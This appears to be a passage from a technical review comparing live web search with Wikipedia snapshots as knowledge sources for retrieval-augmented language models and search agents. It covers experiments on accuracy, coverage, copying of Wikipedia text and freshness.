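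Live search is also at a disadvantage because the reference answers are years old. For example, one question in the example prompts is who is first in the latest FIFA football rankings, and the reference answer is Germany, from a table dated 16 October 2017. If a search engine returned a newer table, a correct answer could be marked wrong. A Wikipedia snapshot from about the time of the annotation avoids this problem.

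Google's results also include Wikipedia, and the dataset contains only questions for which a Wikipedia page once ranked near the top. Lazaridou and colleagues do not describe removing such pages, whereas Piktus and colleagues removed them from their Sphere collection. Some of Google's 85.0% probably came from the same articles that DPR searched. The test therefore compares Google's ranking of the whole web, including Wikipedia, with DPR's ranking of Wikipedia alone.

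HotpotQA and FEVER favor Wikipedia more clearly, because crowd workers wrote the questions and claims from its text. In this respect, Google's near-tie with MDR on HotpotQA is more impressive than its narrow lead over DPR.

### Changing the source and keeping the agent

Later experiments kept the model the same and changed where it searched. In *Search-E1*, Liang, Ma and Chen (2026) trained two search agents from the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with the same training questions, training schedule and search limits. One searched Google through Serper and did not open any pages. The other searched a December 2018 Wikipedia snapshot with E5, a dense retriever, and received three passages per query.

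The basic training method has the agent try each question several times and rewards the attempts that end in the right answer. *Search-E1* adds a step called self-distillation. For each question, it takes a successful attempt that used few searches and trains the agent to search in a similar way without seeing that attempt. The table gives the average exact match over four sets of questions that require combining facts (HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle).

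| Source | Search limit in training | Search limit in the test | Basic training | With self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 4 | 4 | 36.5% | 38.0% |
| Wikipedia | 4 | 8 | 36.7% | 38.2% |
| Google | 4 | 8 | 37.2% | 38.9% |
| Wikipedia | 8 | 8 | 37.1% | 38.9% |

With equal limits, Google led by 0.7 points with self-distillation and by 0.5 without it. Liang and colleagues don't report how much the scores in this comparison vary by chance. In a related test of the same model on seven question sets, the average had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points between training runs. Bamboogle adds to the uncertainty because it has only 125 questions but makes up a quarter of the average here. Each Bamboogle question moves the average by 0.2 points, so three or four extra correct answers would account for Google's 0.7-point lead.

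Changing the training affected scores at least as much as changing the source. Self-distillation added 1.5 to 1.8 points with either source. When the Wikipedia agent could make eight searches per question during training instead of four, it reached 38.9%, the same score as the Google agent.

In one example from the paper, the agent's failure had nothing to do with the source. The agent had to find when the father of Alexander of Masovia, a medieval nobleman, died. Early in training, it searched Wikipedia and received a passage that named the father, Siemowit IV, but then searched for Alexander's death and gave Alexander's date. After more training, it searched for Siemowit IV by name and found the right date, 21 January 1426. Both attempts used two searches of the same collection.

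The result shows that on these questions an agent can use Google snippets in place of Wikipedia passages with little change in accuracy. The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the collection, because the Google agent had newer text but saw only snippets, while the Wikipedia agent had older text in full passages. HotpotQA also favors Wikipedia, for the reason already given.

### Training on one source and answering from another

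Search agents make many thousands of queries during training, so developers have a strong reason to train them on a local copy of Wikipedia even when the finished product will use live search. In *ProMMSearchAgent*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this reduces accuracy. Their agent answers questions about images, for example by identifying a landmark with an image search and then looking up a fact about it with a text search.

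One agent trained with live Google results and another with the dense retriever E5 over a 2025 Wikipedia snapshot, each for one pass through the training data. Across five benchmarks, the agent trained on Wikipedia averaged 48.83%, and the one trained on Google scored 1.88 points higher. Google searches cost $0.50 per thousand calls, while local Wikipedia searches cost almost nothing.

Yan and colleagues describe local training as 13.1 times faster, based on the time taken by tool calls (457 seconds against 6,018). A complete training run would speed up by less unless it spent nearly all its time waiting for search results. The 1.88-point difference measures the effect of the source used in training. Because the paper's evaluations use live web search for text, the difference does not show how well the agent would answer if it had only Wikipedia to read.

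In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Yan and colleagues took 246 cases in which the agent had made a text search. They kept the same queries but replaced Google's results with results from the local Wikipedia index, then had the model answer again. Accuracy was 64.1% with Google and 56.1% with Wikipedia, a difference of about 20 questions.

Of these experiments, this one swaps the sources at answer time most directly. The snapshot was recent, so the difference in dates was smaller than in *Search-E1*, and the agent had trained on Wikipedia, which should have favored the local index if anything. However, the comparison favors Google in one way, because the queries came from runs with Google. If the agent searched more than once, it may have based its later queries on Google's results, and it might have written different ones if it had used Wikipedia from the start.

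The questions' topics may explain why Google's lead was larger here than in *Search-E1*. Yan and colleagues built their training questions from the pictures and stories of news sites such as CNN and the BBC, and they tested the agent on questions about current events as well as general facts. The wider web can help more with such questions than with ones written from Wikipedia paragraphs.

### A larger gain with a second model's help

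*R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger improvement, 18.2% on Bamboogle, when its agent searched Google instead of Wikipedia. The agent, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, had trained with a dense retriever over a 2019 Wikipedia snapshot.

The 18.2% improvement must be relative, because scores on 125 questions can change only in steps of 0.8 percentage points, and 18.2 is not a multiple of 0.8. With Wikipedia, the agent answered 66 questions correctly (52.8%). An 18.2% increase brings that to 78 (62.4%), so the gain is 12 questions, or 9.6 percentage points.

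Even those 12 questions may not be due to Google alone. Web pages were too long for the agent to read, so Song and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, summarize each page first, but they gave the agent the Wikipedia passages without a summary. The agent with Google therefore had a second model to filter out irrelevant text and highlight useful facts. GPT-4o-mini could also have added facts from its own weights, since it answered 24.0% of the Bamboogle questions without retrieval.

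The 9.6-point gain came from combining live search, full pages and a summarizer. A developer might well choose that combination, but the gain can't be credited to the web alone, because the Wikipedia passages weren't summarized. Summarizing them too would have separated the effect of Google from that of the summarizer.

### Skills that carry over from Wikipedia to Google

In *SAGE*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) found that agents trained to search the 2018 Wikipedia snapshot with E5 could switch to Google without further training. To produce the training questions, one model writes difficult questions from Wikipedia documents and another tries to answer them. If a question is wrong or too easy, the first model revises it using the second model's search steps.

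For the test, Xu and colleagues replaced the Wikipedia retriever with the top three Google snippets for each query. On GAIA, a set of tasks for general AI assistants, a 7-billion-parameter agent trained on the new questions scored 24.0%, compared with 15.6% for the best agent trained on existing question sets. On BrowseComp, the scores were 2.6% and 2.1%, a difference of about one question in 200. On a set of specialized exam questions, the new agent did slightly worse, scoring 7.0% against 8.0%.

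The agents had evidently learned something about searching that worked outside Wikipedia, at least on GAIA. This result does not show which source is better, because Xu and colleagues did not run any of these benchmarks with both. But it makes local training more attractive. Together with the small loss that Yan and colleagues measured, it also suggests that the sources for training and answering can be chosen separately.

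### Limiting a search engine to Wikipedia

All the experiments with live Google change both the collection and the ranking. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) instead limits a commercial engine to English Wikipedia and compares it with the paper's own method, SIRA, which searches a local Wikipedia index. Since both search the same encyclopedia, a difference between them should come mostly from how each finds and ranks pages.

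SIRA uses BM25, but a language model chooses extra words for the query. The model predicts which words a page with the answer would contain, without guessing the answer itself. A program then checks the index and drops any word that appears in no document or in too many. The final score of a document d adds the matches for the original question q to those for the extra words q′:

score(d) = BM25(q, d) + w · BM25(q′, d)

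The number w sets how much the extra words count. In the standard version, a language model also adds likely search words to each document before anyone searches.

This can remove BM25's disadvantage against dense retrievers. In one test, Yang and colleagues measured the share of relevant documents that appeared in the top ten results. On Natural Questions, plain BM25 found 45.4%, while E5 and SIRA both found 78.8%. On HotpotQA, BM25 found 61.4%, E5 72.8% and SIRA 75.4%. The best retrieval available over Wikipedia is therefore much better than plain BM25, and it does not have to be dense.

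SIRA's top ten documents contained the answer for 84.7% of Natural Questions items and 77.6% of HotpotQA items. Lazaridou and colleagues reached 85.0% and 55.5% with 50 paragraphs retrieved through Google. A fair share of the large difference on HotpotQA may come from the text searched, since SIRA used a prepared collection of about 5 million Wikipedia documents and Google used the web. Some may also come from giving Google each question without rewriting it.

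Yang and colleagues also compare SIRA's figures with the answer accuracy of six trained search agents, the best of which scored 71.2% on Natural Questions and 69.0% on HotpotQA. They consider this comparison unfavorable to SIRA because an agent can answer from memory when retrieval fails. But having the answer somewhere in ten documents is usually much easier than stating it correctly. Gopher had the answer in its paragraphs for 85.0% of the Natural Questions items but answered only 38.4% correctly.

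### Hard questions with a known page

For the comparison with a commercial engine, Yang and colleagues built BrowseComp-Wikipedia from 232 BrowseComp questions that English Wikipedia alone can answer, and marked the page or pages with the evidence for each. SIRA then had to find one of those pages among 25,587,229 documents. *BrowseComp-Plus*, the earlier version of BrowseComp with a fixed document collection, has about 100,000 documents, so it has far fewer pages that look right but aren't.

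BrowseComp questions usually describe a person or thing without naming it. A question might hint that someone was born in 1927 and acted in American films. For this test, SIRA used Wikipedia's categories instead of the words that a language model adds to documents. It treats a category such as "1927 births" as a single search term, and a program checks that any category the model proposes exists.

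Categories help because BM25 gives rare terms more weight. If n of the N documents contain a term, its rarity weight is

log(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

If 10,000 documents in this index belong to a category, the category's weight is about 7.8. A word that appears in half of all documents has a weight of about 0.7, so one match on the category counts for roughly as much as eleven matches on the common word. A page that matches several such categories can rank above millions of others.

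The commercial system in the test was Perplexity's search engine, limited to pages on en.wikipedia.org. Language models used it as search agents. They could read the titles and snippets of up to 20 results per query and search again for up to 100 turns. Yang and colleagues counted a question as a success if a marked page was among the first 1, 10 or 100 different pages that a system retrieved.

SIRA found a marked page for 9.70% of the questions within one page, 15.27% within ten and 36.14% within 100. The agents with Perplexity's engine did worse at all three limits. (SIRA's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 232, so they may be averages over several runs.)

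Wikipedia contained the answer to every question, yet even SIRA, one of the better-scoring systems, missed the marked page for nearly two thirds of them after retrieving 100 pages. A system's failure on a question like these is therefore not, by itself, evidence that Wikipedia lacks the fact. The problem may be ranking, which adding the rest of the web would not fix and could make worse by adding more pages that look right.

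### Is the comparison with Perplexity fair?

The only real restriction on SIRA was that it could not read its results and use them to write better queries, as the Perplexity agents could. It could still run several BM25 searches and do lookups in the category system. Yang and colleagues present its success as a win for a single well-made query over many rounds of searching, but that description fits their other experiments better than this one.

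The way the researchers count pages may also favor SIRA. An agent often begins with a broad query to learn what is there, and every page returned counts toward its limit. Its first page is the top result of its first query. SIRA could fetch titles and snippets for a final ranking of its pages. If the researchers counted the first page or the first ten after that ranking, they compared SIRA's top-ranked pages with pages from the agents' early exploration. The order doesn't matter when all 100 pages count, so the 36.14% is the safest of the three figures for a comparison.

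The Perplexity agents were told to answer the question and stopped once they had an answer, so an agent that stopped after 40 pages could not find the marked page among the next 60. An agent may also have found the fact on an unmarked Wikipedia page, or answered from its model's training. The test counts all of these as retrieval failures, even when the final answer was right.

The two sides also had different access to the collection. SIRA could check how common each term was and search categories directly, while the agents could only send queries to an engine whose index and ranking they couldn't inspect. For a developer choosing between the two, direct access is an advantage of having a local copy. Perplexity's index may also have lacked some of the documents in SIRA's, or held different versions. The result therefore compares a specially prepared Wikipedia index with a general search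 service, not two ranking formulas on identical text.

A closer test would have the same agent use each tool in turn, with the same instructions, number of pages, and freedom to read results and search again. If the agent still found more of the marked pages with the local index, the search tool would probably be the reason. The present result supports only the narrower conclusion that a well-prepared local index can beat a commercial engine at finding particular Wikipedia pages.

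## What does the web contain that Wikipedia lacks?

Wikipedia leaves out a lot on purpose, and a retriever that searches only Wikipedia can't find the missing facts. Wikipedia's editors generally want independent, reliable publications to have covered a subject in some depth before it gets an article. They also reject how-to guides, business listings and routine news. The web has no such rules, so it contains far more on almost every subject, but only some of the extra text helps a model answer questions.

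### People, practical matters and opinions

Piktus and colleagues give the example of Joëlle Sambi Nzeba, an activist who had no Wikipedia page at the time. She was on a list from Women in Red, a project whose volunteers write missing Wikipedia articles about women. Sphere, their collection of web pages, returned a short biography of her from the website Buala. The same text, in Buala's *Joëlle Sambi*, describes a feminist writer and slam poet who grew up partly in Kinshasa, lives in Brussels and published a novel in 2007. A model with that passage in its prompt could answer a question about her that it couldn't answer from Wikipedia.

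Based on earlier research, *Life Histories of Taboo Knowledge Artifacts* (2024) lists women, countries, mental health, LGBTQ subjects, and hip hop and Latin musicians as subjects that Wikipedia covers poorly.

Estimating how many subjects Wikipedia lacks requires a list from another source. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had the model GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory, starting with the engineer Vannevar Bush and following the links in each article to new subjects. Wikipedia covered 56.7% of the subjects. For the others, the researchers searched 133 selected websites, including government sites, academic publishers and other encyclopedias. Where they found usable evidence, it supported 57.6% of the model's claims, so at least some of the missing subjects are real and documented elsewhere. But a model generated the list, and users may never ask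 about many of the subjects on it.

Wikipedia articles can lack detail. For subjects with a Wikipedia article, Saeed and Razniewski found that Wikipedia neither confirmed nor contradicted 30.5% of the model's claims. Some of these claims may be true details that the article omits, and others may be made up.

The standard test sets contain few practical questions, such as when a clinic opens, but Piktus and colleagues tested their model on nine sets of common-sense questions, which are similar. On PIQA, which covers everyday physical tasks, the model scored 78.7% without retrieval, 79.7% with Wikipedia and 81.7% with Sphere. On NumerSense, where the model fills in missing numbers such as how many legs a bird has, the corresponding scores were 59.7%, 62.3% and 66.7%.

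Sphere did better than Wikipedia on six of the nine sets and tied on one. The researchers used BM25 and the same type of reader for both collections, so the differences probably come from the text. The web passages rarely stated a general rule. For a question about where people like to have coffee, for example, the retriever found a description of someone's dream office with a coffee table.

*The Web Can Be Your Oyster for Improving Large Language Models* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a question about which Korean show had recently been renewed. A CNN article from June 2022 had the answer, *Squid Game*, but the paper's Wikipedia snapshot from August 2019 did not. A newer snapshot would probably have contained it, so the example reflects the snapshot's age more than a gap in Wikipedia's coverage. Wikipedia's lasting gap is in smaller news, such as a council vote or a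 minor league result, which may never get into an article.

The web also has technical documents that an encyclopedia would at most summarize, such as software manuals, lecture notes and worked solutions to problem sets. Many are PDFs, and they can help with exam questions, where Wikipedia is of little use. Wikipedia describes the main positions in a dispute, but someone who wants to know what a party or a newspaper columnist argued last month needs the original statement from the web.

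### Replacing Wikipedia with 906 million web passages

In their main experiment, Piktus and colleagues tested whether this broader coverage improves answers to standard questions. They replaced the Wikipedia snapshot used by the KILT benchmark, which has 22.2 million passages, with the 906 million passages of Sphere. Sphere has about 40 times as much text, all in English and none from wikipedia.org. It is still a small part of the web, because it comes from a single crawl and includes only the pages that a quality filter placed in the top of three tiers.

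The researchers trained a separate Fusion-in-Decoder reader for each task and collection. The reader processes each of 100 passages separately with the question, then uses them all together to write an answer. The table compares results for a dense retriever over both collections and for BM25 over the web. The dense retriever had learned from both Wikipedia passages and web pages. Scores are exact match for the first three tasks and accuracy for the rest.

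| Task | Wikipedia, dense | Web, dense | Web, BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.7% | 73.1% | 78.2% |
| Natural Questions | 51.6% | 48.6% | 46.1% |
| HotpotQA | 38.3% | 31.6% | 34.1% |
| FEVER | 89.0% | 87.4% | 89.1% |
| T-REx | 81.3% | 57.0% | 62.1% |
| Zero-shot relation extraction | 74.0% | 36.6% | 43.9% |

With the better retriever for each task, the web beat Wikipedia by 5.5 points on TriviaQA and was level on FEVER. It was 3 points behind on Natural Questions and 30 behind on zero-shot relation extraction.

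Wikipedia had an advantage because KILT keeps only test items with evidence in its Wikipedia snapshot, while nobody had checked whether Sphere contained the answers. Piktus and colleagues therefore treat the Wikipedia scores as an upper reference point. By that standard, the web did well on the first four tasks.

TriviaQA is the fairest test of the six because it is the least tied to Wikipedia. Trivia enthusiasts wrote its questions independently. But the web's lead there depends on BM25. With the dense retriever, the two collections were only 0.3 points apart. The researchers didn't run BM25 over Wikipedia for these tasks because earlier studies had found it weaker there, so the web's 5.5-point lead reflects a change of retriever as well as a change of collection. Karpukhin and colleagues had earlier found that BM25 over Wikipedia did worse than a dense retriever on TriviaQA, so the web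 is a likely cause of the gain, but this isn't certain because they used a different reader.

The web might also have beaten Wikipedia because trivia sites publish the test questions. Piktus and colleagues removed passages that contained a test question word for word, and the score hardly changed. This filter can miss reworded questions. One trivia page in their examples has a test question about the director Baz Luhrmann with a few words left out. But the researchers note that such pages often don't include the answers.

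### Losses on obscure facts

The web did worst on T-REx and zero-shot relation extraction, where the answer is one property of a person or thing, such as a writer's place of birth. In zero-shot relation extraction, the reader is tested on properties that were not used to train it. Both datasets come from Wikidata, a database of facts closely linked to Wikipedia, and unlike the other tasks, neither is weighted toward well-known subjects. FEVER's claims, for example, came from about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages, and Natural Questions uses questions that people typed into Google.

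Popular subjects appear on many web pages, so even a partial crawl is likely to include a page with the answer. An obscure river or spacecraft might appear on only a few, and the crawl can easily miss them all. Wikipedia may have only one article on such a subject, but a snapshot of Wikipedia is sure to include it.

Accuracy also depended on the kind of fact. With Sphere, the system correctly answered 88.2% of T-REx items whose answer was a country, but only 37.2% of those whose answer was a place of birth and 27.9% of those whose answer was a performer. This may be partly because a reader can often guess a country from other names in a passage.

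These losses show that a collection can be 40 times larger than Wikipedia and still be worse for obscure facts, but those facts may still be somewhere on the web. Sphere had no way to add pages that its crawl happened to miss, whereas a commercial search engine can keep adding pages.

### How often either source was right

Piktus and colleagues also calculated how often at least one of their two best systems was correct. They call this combination an oracle because it always picks the right answer when either system has it. The figures below come from the development sets, so they differ slightly from the earlier ones.

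| Task | Wikipedia | Web | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 55.0% | 46.3% | 65.1% |
| TriviaQA | 71.4% | 78.4% | 86.6% |
| FEVER | 90.9% | 90.7% | 94.5% |
| Zero-shot relation extraction | 72.4% | 38.6% | 77.6% |

On Natural Questions, only the web system was right on about 10% of all questions, and only the Wikipedia system was right on about 19%. On TriviaQA, only the web system was right on about 15%, and only the Wikipedia system on about 8%. Even when one source is clearly better on a task, the other can correct some of its mistakes.

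The oracle is an upper bound, because it has to know the correct answer to choose between the two systems. A real system would sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. The figures probably also overstate how well the sources complement each other. The two systems used different retrievers and separately trained readers, and any two such systems make some different mistakes, even when they search the same text. A second Wikipedia system with BM25 would have shown how much of the gain came from differences between the systems.

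### Why BM25 did better on the web

With Sphere, BM25 beat the best dense retriever by 2.5 points or more on four of the six tasks in the first table, and by 1.7 on FEVER. The dense retriever won only on Natural Questions. This is surprising because the dense retriever was often better at finding passages that contained the answer's words. On T-REx, its top 20 passages contained the answer for 78.1% of the questions, against 70.7% for BM25.

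Many of those passages were about something else. When Piktus and colleagues counted only passages that also named the subject of the question, the dense retriever fell to 23.2% and BM25 to 35.7%. For a question about where Sambi was born, a passage about another writer from Belgium contains the answer but isn't evidence for it. BM25 is less likely to choose that passage because it gives a lot of weight to rare names like Sambi.

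This also helps explain the exception. The main subject's name appears in 99% of zero-shot relation extraction questions but only 36% of Natural Questions. BM25 loses much of its advantage when the question has no name to match.

The training method may have made the problem worse. Nobody had marked the right web pages for these questions, so the researchers trained the dense retriever on the highest-ranked page that contained the answer's words. Some of these pages must have been false matches, and the retriever learned from them as if they were correct. Wikipedia offered better training examples because KILT identifies the passages that support each answer.

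The number of passages mattered too. When the reader saw only one web passage, the dense retriever beat BM25 on all five tasks in this comparison. On TriviaQA, it led by 58.9% to 50.6% with one passage, but BM25 led by 77.4% to 72.6% with 100. The dense retriever was good at choosing its top result, but the rest of its list was less useful.

The test for the subject's name probably undercounts good web pages, because it looks for the title of the Wikipedia article. The Buala biography uses the name "Joëlle Sambi", so it would fail a test for "Joëlle Sambi Nzeba". Wikipedia passages pass more easily, since each one carries its article's title. The low figures for Sphere therefore overstate its problem, but the undercount doesn't explain why BM25 did better on the same pages.

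### How much of the web is copied from Wikipedia

Removing wikipedia.org did not remove all of Wikipedia's text, because other sites copy it. Piktus and colleagues searched Sphere for web passages that shared at least eight consecutive words with a Wikipedia passage. They found almost 46 million, which is about 5% of Sphere's passages and twice the number of passages in Wikipedia itself. These matched 47% of Wikipedia's passages.

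Sphere probably has more of these matches than the web as a whole, because its quality filter used a language model trained on Wikipedia and kept the pages whose wording the model predicted best, which favors copies. A match doesn't prove that a page copied Wikipedia, since eight words in a row can be a book title or a quotation, and sometimes a Wikipedia editor took the wording from the web page.

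All the retrievers returned a disproportionate amount of text that matched Wikipedia. On average across the tasks, it made up about 12 of the top 100 passages from BM25 and about 24 of the top 100 from the best dense retriever. Several pages that seem to confirm a fact may therefore all derive from the same Wikipedia article.

The researchers then removed every matching passage and tested the systems again. With BM25, scores fell in relative terms by about 12% on HotpotQA (from 34.1% to roughly 30%) and about 10% on zero-shot relation extraction. The TriviaQA score fell only from 78.2% to 77.5%, still well above the Wikipedia system's score. Copies of Wikipedia thus account for some of the web's success on questions written from Wikipedia, but for almost none of its lead on trivia. The filter must also have removed some independent pages, so the drops may overstate how much the systems relied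 on copies.

### UniWeb and a search engine for 16 tasks

Sphere is a stored collection, so a commercial search engine might do better on the obscure facts where Sphere was weak. Li and colleagues built UniWeb, a system that uses Google for 16 tasks, including most of those above. They trained one model on all the tasks together, using stored web pages, then tested it with live Google results.

UniWeb searches the web only when the model seems uncertain. It generates 200 answers to the same question and measures their entropy, or how unpredictable they are. If the entropy is above a set threshold, UniWeb sends the question to Google exactly as written, takes the most relevant paragraphs from the top pages and keeps those that make the model more confident. This saves searches and avoids some irrelevant text, but UniWeb doesn't search when the model is confident in a wrong answer.

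UniWeb scored 54.4% on Natural Questions, 77.0% on TriviaQA and 83.6% on T-REx, better than Piktus and colleagues' Wikipedia systems on all three. On zero-shot relation extraction, it scored 72.4%, compared with 43.9% for Sphere. Li and colleagues report 72.4% as the best result in their table, but the table omits the 74.0% that Piktus and colleagues achieved with their stronger dense retriever over Wikipedia.

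The improvement over Sphere suggests that Google can find many of the obscure facts that Sphere couldn't supply. But Google's results normally include Wikipedia, so the facts may have come from there. UniWeb was also trained differently from the systems it was compared with, so the search engine's effect is hard to isolate.

Li and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the knowledge source by replacing Google with BM25 over either Wikipedia or stored web pages. The two tasks below show different patterns. PIQA covers everyday physical tasks and is scored by accuracy. Wizard of Wikipedia contains conversations based on Wikipedia articles and is scored by how many words the model's reply shares with a reference reply.

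| Source | PIQA | Wizard of Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 79.8 | 20.9 |
| Stored web pages, BM25 | 79.5 | 17.2 |
| Wikipedia, BM25 | 77.5 | 16.3 |

On PIQA, stored web pages did almost as well as Google, so the benefit seems to come from the kind of text on the web. On Wizard of Wikipedia, Google did much better than either stored collection, even though the conversations were based on Wikipedia. Better ranking is a more likely reason than wider coverage, since a search engine can help people and models find what is already in Wikipedia.

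Web search did not help on some tasks. On SocialIQA, which is about social situations, UniWeb scored 73.2%, one point lower than a T5 model without retrieval.

### Does the variety reach the answers?

A model can search a varied collection and still write much the same answer each time. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured this in *What and Whose Knowledge?* for 27 models and 155 topics, including democracy, K-pop and the Berlin Wall. They gave each model 200 differently worded requests per topic, such as a request for an essay. They then split the responses into single claims and used a program to group those that meant the same thing.

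To score the variety, they used a measure from ecology called Hill–Shannon diversity,

D = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of claims that belong to group i. If four claims appear equally often, D is 4. If one of them makes up 70% of the total and the others 10% each, D is only about 2.6, because the responses mostly repeat one point. The researchers also adjusted for differences in how completely each sample covered its source, so that a model didn't score higher just because it had written more.

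For comparison, Wright and colleagues applied the same measure to the text of up to 40 top Google pages per topic. These pages averaged 3,110 and the responses of the best model, GPT-5, averaged 2,621, so the pages were about 19% more varied. The researchers consider this difference a minimum because of how they adjusted the samples.

Giving the models web text raised their scores. In a statistical model of all the results, the average score was about 940 when models answered from memory, 1,596 when they received passages from the top 20 Google pages, and 3,111 for the search pages themselves. Retrieval closed about 30% of the gap between memory and the search pages, probably in part because each prompt included at most 1,000 tokens of web text. Larger models gave less varied responses than smaller ones, so using a larger model was no substitute for retrieval.

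More variety is not always better, because the measure doesn't check whether claims are true, and a page full of mistakes can raise the score. Few users would read 40 pages, either. Wright and colleagues did not test models with only Wikipedia passages, so their study shows a benefit from web text over no text, but not over an encyclopedia. The study also covered only topics with fairly good English Wikipedia articles, which excludes subjects like Sambi, where the web has the most to add.

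### Other countries and languages

Wright and colleagues found that web text increased the variety of claims in models' responses more for topics from the United States, India, Russia, France and China than for those from the other countries. They ran the Google searches from the United States, which may have limited what they found about other places. The responses gained more variety where the search pages were more varied, with a correlation of 0.73 across the 12 countries and a group of general topics.

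The same study compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in local languages. For five of eight countries, the responses reflected the English article significantly more than the local one, and the reverse was true for none. The local articles contain claims that the English ones lack, so a developer who uses only an English snapshot loses them, and searching the web in English may not recover them.

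*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested web search in Icelandic, which has only about 370,000 speakers. Before a referendum on whether Iceland should resume talks on joining the European Union, Google's Gemini models answered 287 questions twice, once with web search and once with an archive of about 670 expert-written articles. The archive was much smaller than Wikipedia, and nobody had updated it since 2013.

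Reviewers judged that the answer addressed the question in 91.5% of their evaluations for web search and 48.5% for the archive. The archive did worst on questions about competing political positions, where reviewers judged the question unanswered in 59% of evaluations. Articles from 2013 could not describe the debate of 2026, and a current archive might have done much better, so the 43-point difference does not estimate what Wikipedia would miss. But the web search result does show that the web can have usable text for nearly every question on a national debate, even in a small language.

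Some of that text was unreliable, and reviewers objected to at least one source in 35% of the web answers they examined. The system also missed some obvious sources. Einarsson and colleagues found that none of the 287 web answers cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source.

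## Does live search keep answers up to date?

Live search usually gives a model newer facts than its weights or an old Wikipedia snapshot, but it doesn't guarantee a current answer. The knowledge in a model's weights stops at its training cutoff, the date of the newest text in its training data. A Wikipedia snapshot leaves out any edits made after it was saved. A search engine keeps adding text, but it detects a change to a page only when it visits that page again.

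Training cutoffs are less exact than the dates companies publish. Vu and colleagues found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had been trained on some information from after their stated cutoff of September 2021. *LLMLagBench* (2025) tests models on 1,713 questions about news events of the previous five years, and estimates that a model's knowledge ends at the date of the events where its accuracy drops.

A search engine's delay is harder to measure from outside. *SourceBench* (2026), which grades the sources behind AI answers, suggests that one system scored lowest on freshness because it re-indexes pages less often, but this is a guess. A program that opens a page gets its current text even when the engine's copy is old. But the engine ranks the page by the old copy, so a page that was just updated with the right fact may not appear in the results.

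### Wikipedia's speed and the age of snapshots

Wikipedia itself can change within minutes of an event, even if a model uses an old snapshot of it. According to Michigan Public (2022), one editor recalled that clashes between people editing Queen Elizabeth II's article spiked seconds after the news of her death. *How much is Wikipedia Lagging Behind News?* (Fetahu, Anand and Anand, 2015) cites research on the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan, which found that the Japanese Wikipedia had an article within six minutes and the English one in less than an hour. Nieman Lab reports that editors were still changing the article on the Virginia Tech shooting several times a minute 36 hours after the event.

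People who become newsworthy through an event can wait longer for a Wikipedia article. Fetahu and colleagues note that the article on the Charlie Hebdo shooting appeared on 7 January 2015, the day of the attack, and that the cartoonist Corinne Rey got her own article only five days later. *Black Lives Matter in Wikipedia* (2016) studied articles about the deaths of African Americans that the movement drew attention to. These articles took an average of 361 days to appear before 2014 and 51 days afterwards. Wikipedia is therefore a good source for a new head of government, whose office already has an article, and a poor one for a local death that few editors have noticed.

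A developer can avoid relying on an outdated Wikipedia snapshot by downloading a new copy regularly or having the program read the live article. With a dense retriever, each new copy needs a new index, which takes hours to build.

Many researchers still use old copies of Wikipedia. *HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) tested when a search agent should stop searching, and its test on all of Wikipedia used a 2018 index, as earlier search-agent papers had. The agents that Liang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues trained in 2026 also searched a 2018 copy, although Yan and colleagues used one from 2025. An old copy makes results comparable with earlier papers, but the scores don't measure how well an agent handles current facts.

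### An early test on newer facts

Lazaridou and colleagues tested whether Google search could help Gopher answer questions about events after its training data ended in November 2020. They used SituatedQA, a set of questions whose answers depend on the date, and picked out 80 questions about facts from 2021 or later. Exact match on these rose from 15.8% without search to 22.4% with it. On the full set of questions, it rose only from 26.3% to 28.1%.

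Search therefore helped more with new facts, as expected, but Gopher still did worse on them than on the full set. The researchers suspect that Gopher's old knowledge conflicted with the new pages, but they didn't test this. The sample is also too small to show that the shortfall is real. The score of 22.4% on the 80 newer questions has a standard error of nearly 5 points, about as large as the gap to the 28.1% on the full set. The gain from search on the newer questions is about five correct answers.

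### FreshQA and FreshPrompt

A year later, Vu and colleagues built a larger test, FreshQA, with 600 questions and answers that they promised to keep updating. It has four types of question:

- Never-changing questions have answers that almost never change, such as the breed of dog that Elizabeth II was famous for keeping.
- Slow-changing questions have answers that change over several years, such as how many vehicle models Tesla offers.
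- Fast-changing questions have answers that usually change within a year, such as Brad Pitt's most recent film.
- False-premise questions contain a mistake that the model has to point out. One asks in which round Novak Djokovic lost at the 2022 Australian Open, where Djokovic did not play.

The table shows results from April 2023 on 500 of the questions. FreshPrompt, described earlier, puts dated search results into the prompt. The Google column uses the answer box at the top of the results page or, if there is none, the first snippet.

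| Question type | GPT-4 alone | Google alone | GPT-4 with FreshPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changing | 64.3% | 68.3% | 94.4% |
| Slow changing | 4.0% | 46.4% | 77.6% |
| Fast changing | 12.0% | 32.0% | 59.2% |
| False premise | 33.9% | 11.3% | 71.0% |
| All | 28.6% | 39.6% | 75.6% |

GPT-4 with search results in its prompt beat both GPT-4 alone and Google by a wide margin. Search helped even with facts that never change, so part of its benefit doesn't come from more recent information. However, GPT-4 with search still failed on about 40% of fast-changing questions.

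The overall gain would look smaller to many users, because the scoring gave no credit to an answer with any false or outdated claim. When only the main answer counted, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 46.4% to 77.8% with search, a gain of 31 points instead of 47. Without search, GPT-4 also declined to answer 60% of the questions with fast-changing answers. The table counts these as failures, but declining does less harm than giving a confident answer based on 2021 information.

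The number of search results in the prompt mattered more than their order. GPT-4 scored 61.4% with one result, 70.6% with five, 75.6% with ten and 77.6% with fifteen. Sorting by date had little effect, and even a random order scored only 2.4 points lower. On fast-changing questions, where date order should help most, it beat a random order by only two questions out of 125.

### What newer models know without search

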